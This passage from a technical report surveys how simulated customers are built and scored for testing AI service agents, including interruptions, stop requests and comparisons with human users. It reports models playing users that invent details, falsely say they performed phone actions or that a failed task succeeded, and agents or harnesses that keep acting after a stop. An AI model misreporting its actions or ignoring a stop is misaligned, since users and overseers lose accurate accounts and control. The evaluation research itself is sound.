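| Disclosure | Open with the problem. Give the e-mail address only when asked, and agree to the return only when the agent asks for a yes | First message: "My lamp is too dim, here's my e-mail address, and yes, go ahead." |
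| Acceptable outcomes | A full refund for the lamp to her card. Refuse store credit | "Store credit is fine." |
| Stopping | Leave when the agent has confirmed the return and the amount, or has refused twice | "Great, bye!" while the agent is waiting for her yes |

The list of unknown facts is useful because language models tend to make up missing details. One simulated user in the study by Mehri and colleagues invented a credit card when the booking required one, even though its instructions said that it did not have its card details.

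The acceptable outcomes have to cover every answer the agent might reasonably give. In a retail task from *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the simulated user, Ivan Hernandez, wants to cancel an air purifier if his order has not shipped. If he can't cancel one item, he will cancel the whole order, but only for a refund to a gift card. Otherwise he keeps everything. Without these fallbacks, the model playing Ivan would have to make up a preference on each run.

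The simulated users in τ²-bench can end a conversation with one of three signals: the goal is met, the agent has transferred the call, or the blueprint does not cover what to do next. The third signal helps maintainers find gaps in the blueprint. *Thinkingbox*, the benchmark in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), lets only the agent end the episode and limits the simulated user to ten follow-up messages. This prevents the simulated user from hanging up too soon, but it also means the test cannot show whether a customer would have given up.

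### Controlling what the user reveals

The simplest way to control when a simulated user reveals information is with a sentence in the prompt. The τ²-bench guidelines tell the model playing the user to wait until the agent asks for a piece of information before revealing it. Models often ignore this instruction, so some builders use stricter methods.

*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) stores what the user knows as question-answer pairs. The model playing the user decides whether the agent's question matches one of the pairs. If it does, the model gives the stored answer in its own words. Otherwise, it deflects with a reply such as "Please decide it yourself." The program also records which pairs the agent has asked about, so ordinary code can check whether the agent asked for everything it needed.

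Ruth would need one pair for the e-mail address, another for the items to return and a third for her final yes. The third is easy to forget, but without it, when the agent asked for permission, Ruth would tell it to decide for itself, which the shop's policy does not accept as consent.

A builder can also withhold information from the model. In *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), the simulated user has a to-do list but no access to the preferences the agent is supposed to discover, so it cannot leak them.

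Users may share some facts only if they trust the agent and it asks the right question. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) assigns each fact a depth and a gate, and marks some facts as ones that may never come up. In *CompanionBench* (2026), a state machine opens these gates when the agent responds with empathy and closes them when it lectures or rushes the user. This is far more than a lamp return needs, but it would suit tests of an agent that asks people about debts or health problems.

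### Users with tools of their own

Technical support requires customers to do some things themselves, because an agent can't press a switch on their phone. So the telecom tasks in τ²-bench give the simulated user a simulated phone, with 15 tools that read its state and 15 that change it. The agent has separate tools for the phone company's records.

In one task, John Smith's phone shows "No Service". Before the conversation starts, the environment has switched on airplane mode and unseated the SIM card.

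| The agent asks John to | John's tool call | Result on the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Check the connection | `get_network_status()` | Airplane mode on, SIM invalid, no signal |
| Turn off airplane mode | `toggle_airplane_mode()` | Airplane mode off, still no signal |
| Check the SIM card | `get_sim_status()` | SIM not recognised |
| Take it out and put it back | `reseat_sim_card()` | Full signal |

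The agent sees only John's messages, never the results in the last column. At the end, ordinary code checks whether the phone has service.

John's words must therefore agree with the phone's recorded state. Suppose he reports that airplane mode is off but never calls the tool. The agent wrongly rules out airplane mode, moves on to the SIM card, and keeps looking for other faults when reseating the card doesn't help. If he instead falsely reports that the problem is fixed, the agent closes the case while the phone is still broken. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) recorded both errors from the model Gemma-26B. It wrote that it was turning off airplane mode without doing so, and in another conversation it wrote a celebratory message about sending a picture after the last check had failed.

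To prevent this, the τ²-bench guidelines allow the simulated user to call a tool only when the agent has requested it, limit it to one action at a time and require it to base its replies on the tool's result. Barres and colleagues had two people review each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both sides. The reviewers found errors by the simulated user in 47% of airline conversations, 40% of retail ones and 16% of telecom ones. Errors serious enough to prevent success occurred in 13%, 12% and 6%, respectively.

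Barres and colleagues attribute the lower telecom rate to the phone tools. That is plausible, but the telecom tasks also differ from the others in many ways, and nobody ran the same tasks with and without user tools.

On the telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded 18 percentage points more often and o4-mini 25 points more often when there was no simulated user and the agent had all the tools. Guiding a customer was therefore a large part of the difficulty for those 2025 models.

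### UserProxyBench

UserProxyBench scores the simulated user separately from the agent, on tasks from the τ-bench family. Its User Fidelity Score (UFS) is the share of episodes in which the simulated user followed all its instructions. For an episode i with m criteria,

fᵢ = cᵢ₁ × cᵢ₂ × … × cᵢₘ

UFS = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N) / N

Each c is 1 if the simulated user meets that criterion and 0 otherwise, and N is the number of episodes. One violation makes the episode a failure. The benchmark averages 5.7 criteria per task, so a simulated user with an independent 95% chance of meeting each one would score about 0.75.

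Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the criteria from the blueprint, the standing guidelines, the user's tools and one sample conversation. Each criterion has to quote the instruction it comes from, concern only the user, and be possible to disprove from a trajectory. One criterion for Ruth could be "Does not give her e-mail address before the agent asks." GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the criteria. Opus 4.8 then graded each conversation, one criterion at a time, without being told which model had played the user.

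The final set has 2,141 criteria of four types. They check whether the simulated user invents facts or actions, gives information too early, departs from its goal, or withholds something the agent asked for.

Jain and Sandhu kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and changed only the model playing the user. They ran each of the seven simulated users once on all 375 tasks: 114 in telecom, 50 in airline, 114 in retail and 97 in banking. They could score 2,618 of the 2,625 episodes. The rewards and UFS values below are averages of the four domains, and the costs cover only the user's side of the conversation.

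| Simulated user | Cost per episode | Mean task reward | UFS | UFS in telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.184 | 0.784 | 0.778 | 0.474 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $0.056 | 0.796 | 0.864 | 0.711 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | $0.025 | 0.779 | 0.612 | 0.254 |
| Gemma-31B | $0.018 | 0.737 | 0.845 | 0.781 |
| Gemma-26B | $0.015 | 0.720 | 0.759 | 0.588 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | $0.014 | 0.644 | 0.599 | 0.325 |
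| GPT-4.1-mini | $0.006 | 0.720 | 0.752 | 0.737 |

The same agent scored from 0.644 to 0.796, depending on which model played the customer. It completed 101 of 114 retail tasks when Gemini played the customer and 67 when GPT-5.4-mini did, a gap far too large to be due to chance. An agent's published score therefore means little unless the report also names the model used to simulate the user.

The simulated user broke its instructions in 24.4% of the episodes in which the agent succeeded. *ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which used different models and criteria, found at least one violation in 48 to 61% of successful episodes with five ordinary simulated users.

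All seven models had their lowest UFS in telecom, where the human reviewers of τ²-bench had found the fewest errors. These results are hard to reconcile because the two studies used different models and ways of judging. One reason for the difference may be that tools help keep John's reports about his phone accurate but don't stop him from giving his name and number before anyone asks.

### Telling too much too soon

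Giving information too early was the most common violation, with 480 cases, but it lowered the agent's success rate by only 4.3 percentage points on average. Departing from the goal was rarer, with 134 cases, but lowered the success rate by 51.5 points.

*Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains that the reward in τ-bench depends only on the final database and what the agent tells the customer, so it hardly reflects early disclosure. Ruth's return leaves the same records whether the agent asked for her e-mail address or she volunteered it.

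But the agent has done less to earn the reward. In successful episodes with early disclosure, it made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions on average. If Ruth volunteers her e-mail address every time, an agent that never asks customers to identify themselves can still pass. This is also a problem in training, because the agent receives full reward for conversations in which it had less to find out.

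A single UFS value can also hide what kind of mistakes a model makes. When Jain and Sandhu left out the criteria about early disclosure, Qwen3.6-35B rose from sixth to third and Gemma-26B fell from fourth to last. Early disclosure matters most when testing whether an agent asks the right questions, while invented actions matter more when testing phone repairs.

### Cost, missed errors and single runs

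Jain and Sandhu suggest setting a minimum UFS and choosing the cheapest model that reaches it. If the minimum is 0.84, that model is Gemma-31B. If it is 0.86, the choice is Gemini, which costs 3.2 times as much. For a training run with 1,000 prompts and 64 episodes per prompt, the simulated user would cost about $1,100 with Gemma-31B and $3,600 with Gemini, at August 2026 prices.

The more expensive of the two models may be no better, however. They differ by only 0.019, and with a single run per task, chance could easily produce a gap that large. A builder choosing between them should repeat the runs on their own tasks. Paying for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is harder to justify, since it cost over ten times as much as Gemma-31B and followed its instructions less often.

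The judge also misses errors. In telecom, Jain and Sandhu used ordinary code to compare the user's tool calls with the switches that each task required. In 54 of 658 episodes, the user missed at least one. The judge passed every criterion in 23 of these, and in 20 it passed a criterion directly about the missing action. Counting these errors would lower the telecom scores by 0.009 to 0.070 without changing the order of the models. Code can find such errors only where a task specifies the user's actions, so the other domains have no comparable check on the judge.

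The same model wrote the criteria and graded against them, so it could repeat its own misreadings of a blueprint. One of the researchers checked ten tasks in full and 50 further criteria or judgements, too few to estimate how often the model's judgements are wrong.

### Obedience and likeness to people

UFS measures only how closely a simulated user follows its blueprint, and one that follows it perfectly can still be unlike any real customer. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) aimed instead to make simulated users resemble real ones. It trained a model, UserLM-8b, to write the human side of about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT.

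An AI-text detector gave UserLM-8b's messages an average 80% chance of being written by a human, compared with 90% for real users' messages and 3% for those of GPT-4o playing a user. UserLM-8b was also much better at predicting when a real person would leave the conversation. But in simulated coding and maths conversations, it added demands that were not in its instructions, such as a particular name for a function, at a rate of 43.8%, compared with 1.1% for GPT-4o.

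Real people do this too, but it can invalidate a test that accepts only one correct answer. If Ruth also asks the agent to change her delivery address and the agent does so, the final database won't match the expected one. A test that compares databases therefore needs a simulated user that sticks to its instructions. Testing how an agent copes with untidy requests requires a more lifelike user and a more flexible score.

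Naous and colleagues found that GPT-4o's score as the assistant fell from 74.6 to 57.4 when UserLM-8b replaced GPT-4o as the user. They consider the lower score more realistic, but the experiment had no human users for comparison. UserLM-8b also conveyed less of the information needed for the task, which would lower any assistant's score.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that simulated users tend to reveal more at the start of a conversation than people do. A simulated user that follows an instruction to hold information back at first therefore also behaves more like a person. For other behavior, a builder has to measure instruction-following and likeness to people separately. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) does this for simulated callers and also measures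 how well they expose an agent's weaknesses.

### Checking the checker

A builder can test a fidelity score by breaking the simulated user on purpose. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults, such as changing the user's goal, stopping early or approving broken work, and checked whether existing sets of metrics gave the faulty users lower scores. Two sets detected six of the faults and a third detected five. The combined scores of all three favoured users instructed to approve broken work.

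Zhou and colleagues' own metrics detected all ten faults, though they had designed both. Measuring likeness to real people can mislead. Their normal simulated user talked for longer than real people did, so cutting its conversations short made them look more realistic and raised some scores.

Faults are also much easier to detect across many conversations than in a single one. When Zhou and colleagues tried to separate individual faulty conversations from normal ones, their best metric scored 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Such scores are therefore safer for choosing a simulated user than for discarding single episodes.

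For Ruth, a builder could write one blueprint in which she accepts store credit and another in which she also returns the kettle. If the fidelity score stays the same, the builder should fix the judge before using it to score new conversations.

### Scripted, prompted and trained users

| Type of user | Good uses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted messages | Repeatable checks of a known sequence of requests | Cannot answer an unexpected question |
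| Prompted model with a blueprint | Early tests and varied conversations | Reveals, invents or forgets things |
| Prompted model with stored answers or a task list | Scored tests with one correct outcome | Takes more work to build |
| Model trained to obey | Large numbers of similar episodes | Needs training data and a reliable judge |
| Model trained on real users | Finding problems with untidy, indirect requests | Adds demands and omits facts |

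A simulated user can combine scripted and model-written messages. *Thinkingbox* repeats a scripted opening word for word and has a model write the later messages, so every agent starts from the same request.

ARGUS gives a prompted model a stack of tasks, with the latest on top. Ruth's stack would start with "return the lamp". When the agent asks for her e-mail address, the model puts "give the address" on top. Once she has answered, the model removes that item, and returning the lamp is the current task again. A separate model call then writes her message.

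On retail tasks with a large Qwen model, this method raised a combined score for the user's behaviour from 73.1 to 91.3. Across the models tested, the simulated user still violated a constraint in 21.7% of conversations, compared with 39 to 47% for the other methods. Each message takes two model calls, and an error in the list can carry over into later replies.

Training can reduce the cost. Zheng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to use the stack, and it scored 85.8, compared with 50.3 for the same model with an ordinary prompt. It also did well on airline tasks, which it had not been trained on. The model that judged these conversations had also played the agent, so a builder should check the gain with a different judge.

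Using a more capable assistant model as the simulated user is not a reliable alternative to training a model for that role. Naous and colleagues had an assistant ask the simulated user to answer the user's own question. GPT-4o stayed in the user role in only 39% of these conversations, compared with 80% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini and 94% for UserLM-8b.

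## Simulating interruptions and changes of mind

So far, Ruth has waited for her turn to speak and stuck to one plan. Real customers often write again while the agent is still working, and the new message may change the task. The blueprint can specify what a simulated user will change, but the environment also needs a rule that determines when the message arrives.

### Adding, revising and withdrawing

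Suppose Ruth has asked the agent to return her lamp and arrange a morning collection. She could then change her request in three ways:

- **Addition:** she also wants the parcel label sent to her work e-mail address.
- **Revision:** she meant the kettle, not the lamp.
- **Withdrawal:** she no longer wants something she asked for. This may be one condition, such as the morning collection, or the whole return.

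Withdrawing a condition usually makes the agent's job easier. Withdrawing the whole task may force it to undo work.

The difficulty also depends on when the message arrives. If Ruth switches from the lamp to the kettle before the agent has called `return_items`, the agent has nothing to repair. If she does so afterwards, the lamp is already in the return and the shop allows only one return per order. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort actions by how far an agent can undo them:

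| Type of action | Example in the shop | What a change of mind requires |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Looking up order 5012 | Nothing |
| Reversible | Adding a note to the order | Removing the note |
| Compensable | Sending an e-mail with the wrong date | A correction, though the first e-mail remains |
| Irreversible | Deleting the only copy of a photo | Nothing can restore it |

An action's type depends on the tools available. A refund is compensable if the shop can charge the card again with Ruth's consent, but irreversible if it can't. Even a more capable model can't undo an irreversible refund, but a careful agent can leave irreversible steps until last.

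### InterruptBench

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduces InterruptBench, a benchmark built from 165 web tasks that people had already checked. The agent works on a forum, a code-hosting site, a map, an online shop and the shop's administration pages. Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote each task's original request as a flawed opening request and a later message that corrects it. In an addition, the opening request lacks a detail. In a revision, it contains a wrong detail, and in a retraction, it includes a condition that the user later withdraws. Together, the two messages mean the same as the original request, so the original answer key still works.

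Zou and colleagues time the interruption by first running the agent on the opening request alone and counting its actions. They then replay this run up to 60% of its length, insert the new message and let the agent continue. If the first run took 15 actions, the message arrives after the ninth.

They measure how quickly agents adapt with a success curve:

SR(k) = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1[τᵢ ≤ k]

N is the number of episodes, and τᵢ is the number of actions the agent needed after the interruption to succeed in episode i. The bracket is 1 if the agent needed at most k actions and 0 otherwise. SR(10) is the share of episodes in which the agent succeeded within ten actions after the interruption.

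For additions, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate was about 50% after 10 actions and 55% after 30. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 40% to 44% over the same range, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 33% to 38%. An agent that had not succeeded within about ten actions rarely succeeded later.

Some of these agents would have succeeded without the update. To find out how many, Zou and colleagues also ran each agent without sending the update, but still scored it against the final request. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved without the update, then with it, calculated from their counts of paired runs.

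| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 → 55 | 2 → 54 | 30 → 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13 → 44 | 4 → 41 | 26 → 39 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 → 38 | 5 → 37 | 18 → 38 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12 → 30 | 2 → 26 | 16 → 30 |
| Qwen3 | 8 → 27 | 1 → 26 | 20 → 28 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8 → 22 | 2 → 18 | 13 → 19 |

Revisions are the clearest test, because agents that never receive the correction almost always fail. The retraction scores are harder to interpret, because Opus solved 30% of the retraction tasks without receiving the update, even though every update was supposed to be necessary. In those tasks, the extra condition that the update retracts may have made no difference to the answer, or Opus may have ignored it.

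The comparison lacks runs in which the agent has the complete request from the start, so it is unclear how many failures came from the interruption and how many from the difficulty of the task. *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes such runs for 30 web tasks and five newer models. When the requirements arrived in stages instead of all at once, scores rose in 32% of the model-task pairs, fell in 28% and stayed the same in 40%, so interruptions don't always make a task harder.

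In a typical failure on InterruptBench, the agent was comparing walking and driving times from central Pittsburgh to a university when the user changed the starting point to Randyland, a museum. The agent did not properly update the "From" field, so its answer still used the old route.

### Several interruptions

Zou and colleagues also interrupted agents up to three times, with a mix of additions, revisions and retractions. Opus solved 5% of the tasks with no interruption, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three. Mistral Large 3's success rate rose only from 3% to 14%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 made no further progress after the second message.

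These results do not show that interruptions help, because each message also supplies information the agent needs. A fair test has to keep the final request the same and change only the number of messages. Chen, Yi and colleagues (2026) did this in *EgoUseBench* with agents that shop or search for videos for a person wearing a camera. They compared 46 pairs of tasks and ran each version three times. Inserting an extra request along the way never lowered average success, while splitting one request into two sometimes raised it and sometimes lowered it. Some differences reversed when they repeated the runs.

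### Choosing the moment

InterruptBench's 60% rule is simple, but it can interrupt two agents at very different stages of the same task. Zhang and colleagues instead send a change when a language model judges that the agent has reached a milestone, such as seeing the first list of flights. On average, the first change arrived 57% of the way through a run, close to InterruptBench's 60%, but the standard deviation was 28.5 percentage points. For half of the tasks, the timing of the first change differed by more than 36 percentage points between the earliest and latest agents.

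The timing of the interruption can also change the score. Opus solved 47% of tasks when Zou and colleagues interrupted it at 20% of the run, and 55 to 57% at the three later points. Sonnet did best with the earliest interruption. Zou and colleagues conclude that smaller models handle late interruptions worse, but in their table Haiku and DeepSeek have identical scores on every website at three of the four points. This looks like a copying error, so the conclusion needs checking.

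In DynaRev's 181 tasks, the five models fully satisfied the final request in 28 to 43% of cases. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored highest, just ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash, but it had helped write the tasks and judged the runs. After a request changed, combining all the messages into one rewritten request raised DeepSeek's average score from 0.65 to 0.72, while restarting with a fresh browser lowered it to 0.59.

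### When finished work no longer fits

InterruptBench's updates never invalidate work the agent has already done, so it does not measure whether an agent can undo an action. EgoUseBench does this in a mild form, because items stay in the shopping cart when the request changes. Chen and colleagues write such a change as

(x, G⁻) → (x, G⁺)

Here x is the website's current state, G⁻ is the set of final states that would have satisfied the old request, and G⁺ is the set that satisfies the new one. The message changes the goal but not x, so the agent has to change x to a state in G⁺.

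When changes arrived after the agent had finished rather than while it was working, the success rate on the same 98 tasks fell from 90% to 82% for GPT-6.1 Terra, from 73% to 53% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and from 45% to 30% for Kimi K2.6. In most of the tasks that DeepSeek failed only when the change came after it had finished, it found the right new item but left the old one selected.

An agent can easily remove an item from a cart, but it can only compensate for some actions, such as a booking. In StreamBench, the benchmark in *Revisable by Design*, the user's message contradicts an action of this second kind. When the user cancelled part of the task, DeepSeek-V3 scored 2.80 out of 5 if it read the message and continued, and 3.46 if it undid everything it could and started again. An agent that knew about the cancellation from the start scored 4.94. This gap was much larger than for any other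 type of change. The tools were simulated and a language model gave the scores, so these figures are better evidence of relative difficulty than of results with real services.

### Ruth cancels after the refund

A builder can make the shop episode a stricter test. In this version, the shop issues a refund as soon as it accepts a return, then emails a parcel label. The agent has called `return_items` and `issue_refund`, and the $25 has gone to Ruth's card. Before the agent can call `send_label`, Ruth writes that she wants to keep the lamp after all. The environment delivers her message with the refund tool's reply, so every agent receives it at the same point.

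Restoring the original database would be wrong, because the refund happened and the records must show it. The correct final state depends on the shop's rules and Ruth's answer, so the builder has to specify both in advance.

| Situation | Return | Money | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop can still stop the refund | Cancelled | Refund R88 marked as stopped | Not sent |
| The refund is final, and Ruth agrees to pay again | Cancelled | R88 stays, with a new $25 charge | Not sent |
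| The refund is final, and Ruth refuses or the agent has no tool to charge her | On hold, with a case open for staff | R88 stays, with $25 in dispute | Not sent |

The policy must also settle whether a cancelled return uses up the one return that the order allows.

The agent owes Ruth several messages as well:

- It has stopped the return, and she will not receive a label.
- The shop had already issued the $25 refund when she wrote.
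- If the refund is final, the shop needs her permission to charge the $25 again.
- At the end, it tells her what her card statement will show and whether she can still return the lamp by 4 June, when the 30 days end. If a member of staff has to take over, it tells her that too.

The final database cannot show a missing yes or a label that the agent sent and then cancelled, so τ-bench's two-part score needs a third factor, based on the log of tool calls:

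r = r_state × r_messages × r_stop

The first two factors check the final state and the messages, as before. The third is 1 only if the agent did not call `send_label` after Ruth's message and did not charge her without her agreement. The builder should also run the episode without the cancellation, because otherwise an agent that always forgets to send the label would seem good at stopping.

### Stop requests

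Ruth might instead write only "Stop!" The agent should then make no further changes, but it doesn't know whether she wants the refund reversed. It should tell her what it has already done and ask what she wants. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that halting an agent does not undo its effects on outside systems.

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) measures stopping by interrupting an agent after its first or second command and recording whether the agent stops, whether it acknowledges the request, and how many more commands it runs. A similar test in the shop should count only calls that change something, because the agent may need to look up the refund before answering Ruth.

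A stop can also fail in the software that runs the agent's tools. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a test in which a user interrupted a 30-second command. The software immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but the command ran to completion in all three trials. If this happened in the shop, Ruth could receive a label after the agent had told her in good faith that none was coming.

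A builder should therefore send the stop request before, during and after a tool call, while the software is waiting for approval, and when it is about to retry. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends repeating some of these tests thirty times, because the result can depend on whether the stop request or the next action gets through first.

### Talking over the agent

On the phone, Ruth can interrupt the agent in the middle of a word. A full-duplex voice agent listens while it speaks, so the simulation has to let both sides talk at once. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) divides each call into steps of 200 milliseconds. In each step, the simulated caller and the agent exchange that much sound, which may be speech or silence. The clock stops while a language model decides what the caller will say, so a slow model does not create a pause in the call.

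The agent also has to recognise sounds that are not interruptions. In one *τ-Voice* call, the customer says "mm-hmm" and the agent correctly continues. Earlier in the same call, the customer says "Give me a moment" to somebody else, and the agent stops talking and replies. Such false alarms were common in early 2026. OpenAI's voice model reacted fastest, in 0.90 seconds, but scored only 6% for selectivity, which measures how well an agent ignores sounds that don't call for a response. A test that measured only reaction time would not have detected these errors.

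A newer benchmark, *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tests what happens after a real interruption. It ran five commercial voice agents through 140 cases each. In some cases, the simulated user interrupts while the agent is reading out a list of five results, to ask for a pause or ask a question. The agent should then continue from where it stopped. The test software transcribes the sound that has played, because an agent may have sent several seconds of speech that the user has not heard yet.

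| Voice agent | Time to stop speaking | Resumed after a pause / a question | Information omitted after a pause / a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Live 1.0 | 2.53 s | 100% / 90% | 0% / 7% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 1.69 s | 95% / 55% | 6% / 40% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 2.38 s | 90% / 70% | 43% / 66% |
| GPT Realtime 1.5 | 1.15 s | 80% / 30% | 8% / 61% |
| GPT Realtime 2 | 1.07 s | 5% / 0% | 78% / 80% |

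GPT Realtime 2 stopped soonest but almost never finished its report. GPT Live 1.0 took more than twice as long to stop but left out very little. Each percentage for resuming comes from only 20 cases, so small differences between agents mean little. GPT Live 1.0 had to run in real time, while the others used a clock that the tester could pause, so its reaction time is harder to compare with theirs.

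In other cases, the user makes five requests and withdraws one while the tools are running. GPT Live left out the withdrawn request's result in 40% of these cases, compared with 85 to 95% for the other agents. These figures measure what the agent says afterwards, not whether it stopped or reversed the work.

The recordings for *Joi-Bench-Task* contain no background noise, so the benchmark does not test how these agents handle coughs or other voices in the room. For a phone version of Ruth's cancellation, a builder would need to add such sounds and record exactly what she heard. If she interrupts before the agent has finished telling her about the refund, the agent still needs to give her that information.

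## Comparing simulated users with people

A simulated Ruth can follow her blueprint perfectly and still make the agent look better than it would with real customers. To check for this, a tester has people play Ruth using the same instructions, agent, tools, policy and scoring, so any consistent difference in the results comes from who played the customer.

The tester should compare simulated and real customers separately on their conduct, the agent's success rate and the ratings they give, because a simulated Ruth could write convincingly and still be too easy for the agent to serve.

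### A study with 451 people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, reports this comparison for all 165 airline and retail tasks of the original τ-bench. The researchers recruited 451 people in the United States, and three different people attempted each task, which gave 495 conversations. They then ran 31 simulated users on the same tasks. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

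People wrote quite differently from the simulated users. The table compares them with GPT-4o.

| Share of the user's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switch to another request or approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer returns an air purifier. The human participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273" when the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, and took eight turns to finish the task. GPT-4o, simulating the same customer, answered in full sentences and finished in three turns.

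The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate with the 31 simulated users reached 77.8%, and it was higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people. The four models trained to play users or imitate people, including UserLM-8b, gave lower rates. The researchers attribute those lower rates to the models' poor instruction-following, not to greater realism.

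They describe simulated users as an "easy mode" because they give complete information early and stay cooperative when the agent makes mistakes. This is plausible, but the researchers did not vary these habits separately, so it is unclear which helped the agent most.

### The User-Sim Index

To summarise how closely a simulated user resembles people, the Carnegie Mellon researchers devised the User-Sim Index (USI). For each habit they measured, they calculated

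match = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

Each match compares the simulated user's figure (M) with the figure for people (H). GPT-4o's match is 47.6 for politeness but only 6.7 for short messages. The matches are averaged into four scores: D1 for style, D2 for how much information the user gives and when, D3 for questions and uncertainty, and D4 for reactions to errors.

The index also includes a calibration error, which compares the agent's success with simulated users and with people. The researchers sorted the tasks into five groups by difficulty and calculated

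ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |p_sim(b) − p_people(b)|

Here n_b is the number of tasks in group b, N is the total number of tasks, and each p is the agent's success rate in that group. Because the formula uses absolute differences, a group that is too easy cannot cancel out one that is too hard.

Finally, the simulated users filled in the same survey as the people. The ratings score, called Eval, is 100 minus the average percentage difference between their answers. The index is the average of all six parts:

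USI = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval] / 6

The first column of scores below compares groups of people with one another, which shows the highest score a simulated user could reasonably reach.

| Part | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 26.4 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 71.2 |
| Questions and uncertainty | 88.0 | 74.5 | 50.8 |
| Reactions to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 48.9 |
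| Success, 100 × (1 − ECE) | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.7 |
| **USI** | **92.7** | **76.0** | **60.3** |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulated users, 16.7 points below people. About 7 of those points come from style, which includes details such as how often the user types a dash, and only 0.6 come from success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of the lowest indexes, but the agent's success with it matched the agent's success with people as closely as one group of people matched another. The calibration error is therefore a better guide than the overall index for a builder who wants a realistic success rate.

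More capable models did not reliably score higher. Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 61.7.

The score for reactions to errors is also imprecise, because it counts words such as "frustrated" or "instead" in all of the user's messages, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake.

Zhou and colleagues, the separate team that planted faults in simulated users, also tested the behavioural part of this index. They instructed every simulated user in one group to approve broken work, then checked whether the index could distinguish this group from a normal one. It scored 0.55, little better than guessing (0.5). It scored 0.60 when the users stopped too early and 0.61 when they gave their requirements too soon. A good result on the index therefore does not rule out serious faults.

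### A prompt that made things worse

One possible remedy is to tell the simulated user to behave more like a person. The Carnegie Mellon researchers tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. They prompted it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors.

| | People | Usual prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
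| Share of words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages showing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| USI | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The simulated user became less polite and less forthcoming, as intended, but it expressed too much uncertainty and showed even less emotion. Overall, the index fell by 6.3 points.

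Part of this fall comes from very rare behaviour. When emotional messages dropped from 1.3% to 0.7%, the match score for that behaviour fell from 100 to 70, although only a handful of messages may have changed. The rise in calibration error is more worrying, because it means the agent's success rate with simulated users moved further from its success rate with people. The experiment was small, so a better prompt might still work, but a builder would have to test it against people.

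### When the customer and the task reward disagree

After each conversation, the participants said whether the agent had completed their task. Their answers were only weakly related to the task reward. They judged the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those with a reward of 1. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and other qualities were nearly the same whether the reward was 0 or 1.

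When a person reports a success and the reward is 0, either can be wrong. Ruth cannot see the order records, so if the agent returns her kettle as well as the lamp but mentions only the lamp, she will report a success, and the reward of 0 is correct. But if the task accepts only one of two cards that would suit her equally well, she can be rightly satisfied while the agent gets 0.

Some of the 33% may be refusals that the agent handled properly, because the reward was 1 in 81% of cases where participants reported that the agent had clearly explained why the policy forbade their request. A builder needs both the reward, which is based on the records, and the survey, which measures what the customer believed afterwards.

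A simulated user's opinion cannot replace the survey. On average, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-level scale. However, the participants' chat window also showed some of the agent's reasoning and tool use, which may have made the agent seem more mechanical to them.

### Differences between groups of people

*Lost in Simulation*, by Seshadri and colleagues, compares simulated users with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The researchers ran each τ-bench retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. Participants each completed four of these 18 tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent.

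With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. With the simulated user, it succeeded 50.0% of the time, a rate guaranteed by the choice of tasks. The average difference is 4.8 percentage points, but the calibration error is 15.1 points because the simulated user made some tasks too hard and others too easy.
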